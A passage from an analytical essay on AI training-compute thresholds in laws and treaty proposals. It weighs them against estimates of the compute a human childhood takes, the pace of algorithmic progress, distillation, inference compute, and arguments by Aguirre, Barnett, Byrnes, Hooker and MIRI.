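The tests justify setting the threshold above the training compute of 2024's models, but they do not show that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP. If every tested model was trained with less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP and none was dangerous, thresholds of 5 × 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 would all exclude them. The tests give no reason to prefer 10^26 to 10^27, because nobody had yet tested a model between the two.

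Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute supported the bill, defended the general use of training compute as a measure, saying that "by general consensus" it was "sort of the best thing we have". His remark doesn't explain the choice of 10^26.

The same 10^26 threshold has since appeared in SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Korean decree and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Their drafters probably copied it, since none of these laws came with a separate published derivation, so their agreement is not much evidence that 10^26 is the right level. The later laws also cover different models, because no known model had reached the threshold in 2023, while the largest ones, such as Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, now exceed it.

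### What a run of that size cost

Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, a 2024 post by one of Anthropic's founders, calculated what it cost to reach each threshold in early 2024. He assumed an H100, then Nvidia's latest AI chip, which can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second. At 40% efficiency, it does 2.9 × 10^18 in an hour. Reaching 10^26 therefore takes

10^26 ÷ (2.9 × 10^18) ≈ 35 million chip-hours,

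or about five months on 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $69 million. Clark added half again for bugs and failed runs, which brought the total to $104 million. A run of 10^25 would cost a tenth as much, about $10 million.

Heim and Koessler's figures are close to the $70 million and $7 million that Clark estimated before allowing for failures. The Commission, citing Epoch AI, says a run at its threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Part of the difference may come from what each estimate includes. Heim and Koessler counted only chip rental for the final run, at a price they described as optimistic, and left out staff and earlier experiments.

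Clark's calculation helps explain the $100 million test in SB 1047. In 2024 a run of 10^26 FLOP cost roughly that much, so the two tests would have covered nearly the same models. As computing gets cheaper, the $100 million test exempts more models above 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler report that the compute a dollar buys from AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that pace, Clark's $104 million run would have cost about $52 million by 2026. A developer could then have trained a model with almost 2 × 10^26 FLOP and still been exempt under SB 1047.

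The price also explains why the European threshold applies to more companies. Clark thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but that many companies, probably including France's Mistral, had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more developers than it expected. By 2025 a Commission spokesman had acknowledged that "large numbers of models" would probably be above 10^25, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

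### No official appeal to the brain

There is no sign that anyone derived a legal threshold from the compute of a human childhood. None of the Commission's explanations of 10^25 or 10^23 mentions the human brain, and neither do Article 51 and Recital 111. The American order's definition of covered models gave two numbers but no reason for them. Wiener's letter, as quoted, relied on tests of existing models.

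A human benchmark would also fit poorly with the European definition, under which a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The best model on the market would meet this definition even if it were far less capable than a ten-year-old, and an average one might not meet it even if it were far more capable than any adult. The compute of a childhood also stays the same, while Heim and Koessler conclude that the threshold should move as the leading models improve.

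Some of the legal thresholds are close to a childhood's 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The Treasury's threshold of 10^24 FLOP for biological models is 1.8 times a childhood's compute at the central estimate of the brain's rate, and the Commission's 10^23 FLOP is a little less than a fifth of it. The Commission based its figure on the size of a small language model, so its closeness to a childhood's compute is a coincidence.

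### Selecting, presuming danger and forbidding

Heim and Koessler recommend using training compute as a first filter, to select which models need closer scrutiny. Regulators in other fields use different measures to decide what needs assessment, and crossing the threshold doesn't prove harm in either of these two cases. The EU's Digital Services Act requires websites with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, and American environmental regulators begin a detailed assessment once a pollutant passes a certain concentration.

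Heim and Koessler distinguish three ranges for a compute threshold, based on the leading models of mid-2024. A threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 would cover only models more advanced than those leaders, because the abilities of such models are the hardest to predict. One between 10^25 and 10^26 would also cover the leaders, so that governments could check what companies said about them. One between 10^24 and 10^25 would add a margin of safety but burden many developers whose models turn out to be harmless. The executive order took the first approach and the AI Act the second.

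The order, SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Korean act all use compute mainly to select which developers must report, test, publish or manage risks. Passing 10^26 FLOP does not establish how dangerous a model is. The Commission also uses its 10^23 FLOP threshold for selection, but to identify versatile models rather than the largest developers.

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold goes further because the law infers a level of risk from it. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must reduce systemic risks unless it can show that the model has none. Heim and Koessler think that compute alone should not decide which safety measures a developer must take, but they consider the Act broadly compatible with that view. Developers can challenge the presumption of risk, and the measures in the accompanying code of practice can vary with test results.

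Heim and Koessler also argue that stricter duties should come with higher thresholds, because compute is a rough measure and heavy duties could otherwise fall on harmless models. Existing laws follow nearly the opposite pattern. California requires mainly transparency above 10^26, the EU requires risk reduction above 10^25, and the Treasury bans certain investments at the same 10^25. The laws have different purposes, so they need not form a single scale, but it would be wrong to read California's higher figure as the point where lawmakers thought the greater danger began.

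The Treasury rule is the only one of these laws that uses a compute figure to ban something outright, and it bans investing in a model rather than training one. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would ban releasing a model above 10^26 without federal testing, but a developer that took part in the testing could still train it. A cap on training itself, which some treaty proposals include, would make the exact number matter much more, because a developer would have no chance to show that its model was safe.

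## Whether the childhood range supports the legal thresholds

Estimates of the brain's compute bear on whether the legal thresholds are set at a sensible level, although lawmakers did not derive the thresholds from the human brain. If a human childhood takes less compute than a threshold, a machine that learned as efficiently could reach human ability without coming under the law. At the central estimate of the brain's computing rate, 10^15 FLOP/s, a childhood takes about 6% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 0.6% of California's 10^26. Whether those thresholds are too high depends on the brain's true rate, how quickly algorithms improve, and what the thresholds are for.

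### Break-even rates

The break-even rate for a threshold is the brain rate at which an 18-year childhood would take exactly that much compute. To find it, divide the threshold by the 5.7 × 10^8 seconds in 18 years:

- 10^23 FLOP gives 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s.
- 10^25 FLOP gives 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s.
- 10^26 FLOP gives 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

If the brain runs more slowly than the break-even rate, a childhood falls below the threshold.

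The whole mechanistic range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, is below the break-even rate for 10^26. At the top of the range, a childhood takes 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Exceeding 10^26 at that rate requires both a 30-year childhood and the full adjustment for a child's higher glucose use, which together give 1.3 × 10^26. The break-even rate for 10^25 is in the upper part of the range, so a childhood could be above or below that threshold. The break-even rate for the European Commission's 10^23 threshold is in the lower part.

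Other methods give different answers. The table shows whether an 18-year childhood would be below or above each threshold. "Either" means the threshold falls within the method's range.

| Method | Brain rate (FLOP/s) | 10^23 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina estimate | 10^14 | below | below | below |
| Counting synapses and signals | 10^13 to 10^17 | either | either | below |
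| Merkle's energy estimate | 2 × 10^15 | above | below | below |
| Image classifiers and the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | either | either | either |
| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | above | either | either |
| Deep networks fitted to the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 | above | either | either |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10^20 to 10^21 | above | above | above |

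The table has no row for the physical ceiling of about 10^21 FLOP/s because it is only an upper limit. A childhood's total compute could be above or below all three thresholds and still be consistent with that limit.

If each of Carlsmith's probabilities is spread evenly over the orders of magnitude it covers, the chance that a neuron-by-neuron model could match the brain at or below the break-even rate is roughly 34% for 10^23, 64% for 10^25 and 76% for 10^26. The chance would be somewhat higher if programs of any design counted, since some might need less compute than a model of every neuron.

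Finding that a childhood uses less compute than a threshold is also stronger evidence than finding that it uses more, because it means at least one kind of learner reaches human ability below the threshold. If a childhood uses more, a more efficient learner might still reach human ability below the threshold. A high estimate of the brain's compute rate therefore weakens the case against a threshold but is not evidence for the threshold.

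### The argument that the thresholds are too high

The case against the thresholds can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

- The compute of a childhood is enough to learn to perform at a human level.
- AI developers will find algorithms that learn as efficiently as a child does.
- A compute threshold should catch systems that perform at a human level.
- Therefore, thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are too high.

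The argument also assumes that the brain rate is below the break-even rates, which is likely but far from certain for the 10^25 threshold. The premise about childhood is less doubtful than those about future algorithms and the purpose of thresholds, because children do grow into adults. But it holds only for a learner that starts with what a newborn inherits and has a child's experiences.

### How quickly algorithms are improving

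Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. In the standard estimate, published in 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for pre-training, the main training run, fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023.

Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. They assumed that

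capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much additional compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe. On average, k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means that the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Among the models with the best algorithms for their time, the fall was about ninefold a year, with estimates from 3 to 40. The range is wide mainly because k is hard to pin down. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly fall, while Llama 3.1 gives a thirtyfold one.

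The highest of these estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. For each capability level, the analysis fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median line showed the compute needed falling 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines showed it falling 60-fold. The author's forecast for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

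At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed, which excludes gains from balancing the two better. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, but cheaper chips and competition also lower prices, so the study attributed only about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. It also measured the cost of running models, which can fall at a different rate from the compute needed to train them.

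The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, while MIRI's also includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It criticises fitting lines to the most efficient models, because each line often has only a handful of points, and one such line implied a yearly fall of 30,000-fold. Its own best guess, including all stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

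### How long the gap would take to close

The 10^26 threshold is about 176 times the central estimate of a childhood's compute. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls r-fold each year, that gap closes in ln(176) ÷ ln(r) years. The table also gives the time to close the 17.6-fold gap between a childhood and 10^25.

| Yearly fall | Source of the rate | Years to close the gap from 10^25 | Years to close the gap from 10^26 |
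|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, at fixed data and model size | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| 3-fold | The 2024 estimate | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 20-fold | MIRI, forecast | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 0.7 | 1.3 |

These periods begin when a developer first reaches human-level performance with the given amount of compute, not when a law sets its threshold. If the first such system takes 10^27 FLOP, the gap is ten times larger. It would then take 6.8 years to close if the compute required falls threefold each year, or 3.4 years if it falls ninefold.

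The answer depends as much on the brain's rate of computation as on the pace of progress. If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, the compute of a childhood is less than twofold below 10^26 FLOP, and the gap would close in about six months if it shrank threefold each year. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the gap is 17,600-fold and would take almost nine years to close at the same pace.

### Why the extrapolation may fail

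The calculation assumes that algorithms improve as quickly for small training runs as for large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested this assumption. Earlier work had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed well-known improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the individual savings suggested that a modern model should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network, but the measured advantage was 7.9 times.

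Most of the remaining gains came from replacing LSTMs with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from adopting the Chinchilla scaling laws for balancing a model's size against its data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured in orders of magnitude. Both changes matter more in larger runs. According to Epoch AI, for example, a Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

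This matters because the argument against the thresholds extrapolates downwards, from 10^26 FLOP to less than 10^24. If the savings depend on scale, each improvement shrinks the run needed for human-level performance, so the next improvement applies to a smaller run and saves less. Progress would slow as the requirement approached a childhood's compute.

But the experiments do not show that it would stop. Their runs used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the results for larger runs are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Even so, the extrapolated gain is 2.23-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP, which is less than a childhood's compute. At that rate, the 176-fold gap would close in 6.4 years. The experiments also left out most of the gains from better data.

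Epoch AI suspects that better data may be the main cause of recent progress. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so tenfold yearly progress would make it about a million times as efficient, yet the designs of the two models are not that different. Developers now filter their text heavily and train models on text written by other models. If much of the saving in compute comes from learning from a stronger model, it depends on someone having trained that model first. A small model that reached human level this way would not show that a childhood's compute is enough without a stronger model to learn from.

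Benchmark scores may also exaggerate progress, since developers can train models to do well on particular tests. A model that reaches an old score with less compute has not necessarily become more like a child, who learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model is trained on. The extrapolation assumes that human-level learning is a point on the scale that benchmarks measure, but nobody has established that it is.

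A shortage of research compute is unlikely to prevent researchers from finding efficient algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took no more compute to develop than GPT-2 took to train, and nine took a negligible amount. The original experiments on the Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, far below any legal threshold. These figures exclude failed experiments and later tests at a larger scale, so the research used more compute in total. Researchers can find important improvements with little compute, but this does not show that an algorithm as efficient as a child can be found.

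The evidence therefore makes it plausible that human-level performance will eventually take no more than a childhood's compute. It does not show when this might happen, and the yearly rates do not show that the compute needed will keep falling to 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Laws that select large developers

The premise that a threshold should catch every human-level system fits some laws better than others. California, New York and South Korea use 10^26 FLOP mainly to select developers for scrutiny. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls for thresholds that governments can easily update. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the 10^26 threshold is meant to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems.

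A law of this kind can miss many human-level systems and still achieve its purpose if it covers the developers who build the first ones. It probably would cover them, because a company that discovered how to train a human-level system on one childhood's compute would have a strong reason to try the same algorithm with 1,000 times as much. If more compute made the system better, the company's next model would exceed 10^26 FLOP. The law would miss a company that stopped at the small model, or one that learned the method later and could not afford a larger run.

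Lowering the threshold to a childhood's compute would extend the law to models from universities and small firms. At the early 2024 prices that Clark used, that much compute (5.7 × 10^23 FLOP) cost about $400,000, and falling chip prices would have brought that to about $200,000 by 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The lower threshold would cover all of those and more. Most of the covered models would be far below human level, because their algorithms learn much less efficiently than a child.

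The childhood argument does not justify changing the thresholds in these laws now, but it does give regulators a reason to watch for efficient algorithms spreading to developers the laws do not cover.

### Laws that presume danger

The argument counts more against the EU's threshold, because the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models. If a model could reach those capabilities with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the presumption would not cover it. The Commission could still designate the model individually, but it would first have to learn that the model existed and what it could do.

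DeepSeek-V3 is a similar case that does not depend on any estimate of the brain's compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes it as near the state of the art in August 2025, although it took only 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It is better evidence of a gap in the presumption than a childhood is, because anyone can test the model.

Human level is also an awkward definition of danger. A specialised model could help someone make a weapon without matching a person at most other tasks. A general system with ordinary human ability might be more dangerous than any one person, because its developer can run many copies. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model can run millions of copies of it. The compute of a childhood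 doesn't measure the danger from specialised models or from running many copies of a general one.

The gap does not necessarily call for a lower threshold either. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms give regulators reasons both to lower a threshold and to raise it. Developers can reach a dangerous capability with less compute, which favours a lower threshold. But more small developers can also train such models, which makes a low threshold more burdensome and harder to enforce. Raising the threshold could also make sense if regulators learn that models above it are safer than they feared, or if society becomes better at defending itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

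The argument gives some reason to expect that efficient models will escape the EU law's presumption, but it cannot supply a replacement threshold. The mechanistic range would put the new threshold anywhere from 6 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the top of that range is higher than the current threshold.

### Hooker's case against fixed thresholds

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) objects to the thresholds on broader grounds that don't involve the brain. It argues that no law has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a smaller or larger number, and that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for any fixed number to last. Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next word much more reliably than they predict when a particular dangerous ability will appear.

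Her main evidence is that small models have been catching up with large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B, which has 22 times as many parameters. These comparisons show how much models gain from better data and training methods, but they are based on model size rather than training compute. A small model can take a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough text, so the gaps in compute may be smaller than the gaps in size.

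Hooker thinks fixed limits suit quantities that stay stable, such as blood alcohol or the weight of newborns. She recommends an AI threshold that adjusts automatically, covering perhaps the top 5% to 10% of each year's models. She would rank the models on an index that combines compute with other measures of risk, such as tests of biological knowledge.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the use of thresholds as a first filter, with later tests to determine which models are dangerous. Most of the measures in Hooker's index require a finished model, so they could not replace compute at that first stage. With a percentile threshold, a developer also cannot know whether its model will be in the top 10% until others have released theirs.

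The reply is convincing for laws that mainly require reports and tests. It is less convincing for the EU's presumption, and it does not answer Hooker's objection that the particular numbers lack justification. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers favour well-designed compute thresholds, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and some would accept them only in combination with more direct measures of risk.

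An adjustable threshold would still have to follow something, such as the largest training runs or a fixed level of capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute of the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold that followed them, as would suit a law meant to select the largest developers, would rise from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in two years. A law that presumes models above the threshold are dangerous would be better suited to a threshold that followed a fixed capability, which would fall to about 10^25 FLOP over the same period if algorithms became three times as efficient each year. A childhood's compute would not change, so it could not guide either adjustment.

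### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, can reduce the compute that training takes. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the performance of its larger teacher, BERT, and took only 3% as much compute to train. If a developer could do as well with a teacher that took 10^26 FLOP, the student would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the American and European thresholds.

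The EU's method of counting closes only part of this gap. Developers must include the compute used to generate synthetic training data that are not public, but generating text takes much less compute than training the model that generates it. If a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens at two FLOP per parameter per token, it adds 2 × 10^23 FLOP to the student model's total, a fiftieth of the EU threshold.

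One reply is that a threshold still covers the teacher, so regulators can examine the abilities that a student might inherit. This works if the teacher's developer is subject to the same law and knows who is using its outputs. New York's original definition also covered the students, but applying it requires regulators to establish where a model's training data came from, which is much harder than adding up chip-hours.

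### Compute used after training

A model can also improve by using more compute when it answers a question, for example by reasoning at length or trying many solutions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the thresholds in the AI Act and the revoked American order do not count this inference compute. Ord suggests, as a rule of thumb, that each extra order of magnitude of inference compute is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform about as well as one trained with 10^27 FLOP.

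By the same rule, a model trained with one childhood's compute would need about 1,600 times the usual inference compute to make up for the 176-fold gap to 10^26 FLOP. The studies behind Ord's rule give values from 0.5 to 1, so the multiple could be anywhere from 176 to 31,000. Like the legal thresholds, the childhood figure leaves out inference. It doesn't count the thinking an adult does after growing up, which at 10^15 FLOP/s comes to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year.

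Extra inference can only partly substitute for training compute. It helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods stop improving after a certain point. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected improvements made after pre-training to be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but not to let a model skip several generations. Reasoning models have since weakened that argument. Ord thought that OpenAI's deep research system, released in early 2025, might already outperform a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP, even though it was trained with less compute than that.

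Another reply, in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), is that dangerous amounts of inference may require large clusters of chips, which governments could monitor. But Ord notes that developers can spread inference across many sites more easily than training, so a regulator looking for one large cluster might not find one.

If inference compute counted toward the legal total, the same model could be below the threshold for one user and above it for another. Training compute is fixed once a model is finished, but inference compute depends on how each customer uses it. As a possible fix, Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models that have had extra training to make good use of inference compute. Regulators could still apply this threshold before release, but they would have to decide what counts as such training, and most leading models now have some.

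## The childhood figure in arguments over caps and pauses

People on both sides of the debate over stopping AI development have cited the compute of a human lifetime. Anthony Aguirre mentioned it while arguing for a hard limit on training, and Matthew Barnett used it to argue that a long pause would be hard to sustain. Byrnes expects human-level AI to need so little hardware that rules about compute could not contain it. A proposed treaty would cap training at 10^24 FLOP, which is less than twice the central estimate for a childhood, but the cap comes from other reasoning.

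### Aguirre's limits

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that governments should prevent the development of AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. A footnote in a February 2024 version of the essay gave the lifetime calculation. A brain running at 10^16 FLOP/s for 30 years would perform about 10^25 FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took to train.

The match depends on the assumed speed of the brain and length of childhood. Aguirre's figure for the brain's speed is ten times Carlsmith's middle estimate, and 30 years is long for a childhood. Using 18 years and Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s gives about a seventeenth as much compute.

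Aguirre based his case for a limit mainly on GPT-4's performance. He thought society could probably manage models of about that strength, but not much stronger ones. In the 2024 version, he left the numbers open, calling for a maximum of N yottaFLOP for training (one yottaFLOP is 10^24 FLOP) and M petaFLOP/s for running a model (one petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s). He set both to 10 in an example showing that the rules would not affect owners of gaming cards. The resulting values, 10^25 FLOP and 10^16 FLOP/s, are the same as his figures for a human lifetime and a human brain, but he did not propose them as the limits.

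The 2025 version does propose limits, and they are much higher, at 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running. Aguirre notes that 10^27 was more than any existing system had used, and that a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a different number. The training cap is 100 times his own figure for a lifetime and about 1,750 times the central estimate for a childhood. GPT-6 Astra's training has since come close to the cap, which would now block a significantly larger run.

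The running limit matches an estimate elsewhere in the essay. Aguirre calculates that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in the ARC-AGI test. A competent person solves one in 10 to 100 seconds, so o3 would need about 10^20 FLOP/s to match that speed. That is 100,000 times the central estimate for a brain, and a computer running at that rate would perform a childhood's worth of operations in about an hour and a half. If the limit came from this estimate, it is based on how much computation one early reasoning model used, which is a poor guide to what later models will need.

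Aguirre also estimates that a model needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person, but the calculation appears to contain a thousandfold error. Aguirre assumes that GPT-4 used 560 trillion FLOP per token and that seven tokens a second would match the speed of human thought. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, so GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have covered only 12 billion tokens, a twenty-fifth of what GPT-3 was trained on. At 560 billion FLOP per token, it would have covered a more plausible 12 trillion. Matching human speed would then take about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is far below the central estimate for a brain, so the calculation would not independently support the usual brain estimates.

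Aguirre's *Appendixes* (2025) explain how the limits could work. The US government would first ask companies to stop any run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, then require them to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. Connected groups of chips capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing. An international agency would later enforce the limits and could lower them as algorithms improved. A model's total would include the compute used to train any larger model that supplied its training data, so developers could not use distillation to get under the cap.

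The cap is meant to prevent superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Aguirre doubts that a compute limit would prevent human-level AI unless the limit were quite low, so he would discourage such systems mainly through liability. Developers of AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if they were not at fault. But they could claim an exemption for models that used at most a tenth of the compute the caps allow. A system that learned as efficiently as a child would need only 0.6% of 10^26 FLOP, so its developer might qualify for the exemption despite having built the kind of system the rule targets. Aguirre's separate safety rules, which depend partly on what a system can do, would still require approval before training.

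### The price of a childhood's compute

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) starts from Carlsmith's estimate and concludes that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million at the time.

In June 2025, a commenter in an online discussion of Byrnes's views gave a similar price of about $200,000 for the compute of a human lifetime, which the commenter put at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and expected it to fall to about $30,000 in five years. The table applies the same prices per FLOP to an 18-year childhood at different assumed rates of brain computation.

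| Brain rate (FLOP/s) | Childhood compute (FLOP) | Price in 2025 | Expected price in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5.7 × 10^21 | $3,800 | $570 |
| 10^15 | 5.7 × 10^23 | $380,000 | $57,000 |
| 10^17 | 5.7 × 10^25 | $38 million | $5.7 million |

These prices cover only the computation for one run. The commenter argued that researchers can now afford many experiments on the scale of a human lifetime, and some much larger ones, making someone more likely to find a better way for machines to learn. But the commenter did not think this kind of argument alone should put the chance of human-level AI within ten years above about 25%.

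Barnett was more concerned with what falling prices would do to a pause. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He argued that a temporary pause could easily become permanent because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe.

Such a pause would become harder to maintain every year. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so if an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, hardware progress could cancel the increase within about a decade. Algorithms also improve, and Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. Much algorithmic progress comes from small experiments and published papers, so stopping it would require governments to monitor researchers and restrict what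 they publish.

Countries would also have a strong incentive to break the agreement. Barnett compares them to tax havens, which survive even though most governments would like to eliminate them, because each one profits from undercutting the others. He expects advanced AI to be far more profitable than being a tax haven. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he acknowledges this is uncertain.

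The 10^24 figure supports only part of this argument. It suggests how little compute training might need if algorithms learned as efficiently as people do, but it does not suggest that they will. When a commenter raised this point, Barnett replied that he had only said "eventually", and that algorithms would keep improving during a pause unless governments stopped them. He also thought evolution's contribution must be small because the genome is small, though the genome's size does not show how much search went into evolving it.

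Barnett also assumes that a ban would not slow progress in hardware. That may be too pessimistic. Aguirre points out that only one company makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and that another manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Governments could therefore restrict the production of better chips much more easily than the spread of better algorithms.

### A single gaming card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes compares his upper limit of 10^14 FLOP/s for human-level AI with the RTX 4090, a gaming card that performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He has since written that he expects one gaming card to be enough to train such an AI from scratch as well as run it. If he is right, neither capping large training runs nor tracking data-centre chips would contain human-level AI. Governments would have to monitor home computers.

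At a brain rate of 10^14 FLOP/s, a childhood takes 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which one RTX 4090 would need about 22 years to perform. Aguirre lists the same card at 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s for less precise arithmetic, which would shorten the time to five or six years. Training in a few months requires a further saving, such as the hundredfold reduction Byrnes allows for running the brain's algorithms directly. That would reduce the total to 5.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 80 days at the card's slower speed. Byrnes's conclusion about regulation therefore depends more on that unsupported factor, or a similar saving, than on his estimate of the brain rate.

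Another objection, from a commenter, is that an efficient new method would probably start out inefficient, and developers would run it on large clusters, perhaps combined with language models. On this view, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automated large parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence. Compute rules could then cover the first dangerous systems, even if they could not contain the later ones. Byrnes expects a more sudden change, and estimating the brain's operations per second would not show which of them is right.

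### MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could still use existing models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, but developers could not add more than 10^23 FLOP of training to them.

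MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives caution as the main reason for these numbers, since nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. Scaling laws cannot settle the question, partly because they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

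MIRI also thinks that leading models may already be close to having dangerous abilities. AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and AI may soon be able to do AI research by itself. MIRI therefore set the cap well below the compute of the leading models, although it did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense.

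The cap also allows for algorithmic progress before the treaty takes effect, which MIRI imagined happening in one to two years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve as much as one of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI chose the cap. DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, is within that range. MIRI set the lower threshold at 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident.

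None of MIRI's reasons for the cap involves the human brain. The cap is 1.8 times the central estimate for a childhood, but those reasons would support it equally well if neuroscientists had estimated the brain's compute at 10^13 or 10^17 FLOP/s. The closeness of the two numbers is therefore not independent evidence for either.

The childhood range does show how little a cap of 10^24 FLOP could guarantee without other measures. Spreading Carlsmith's probabilities evenly over the orders of magnitude they cover, as before, gives about a 49% chance that 10^24 FLOP would be enough to run a neuron-by-neuron model through a childhood, and about a 19% chance that 10^22 would be. An algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person could well produce human-level AI within the cap, and might do so below the level that requires monitoring. MIRI accepts that its cap is a gamble, but it is betting that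 10^24 FLOP will not be enough for superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty begins.

### Restricting research

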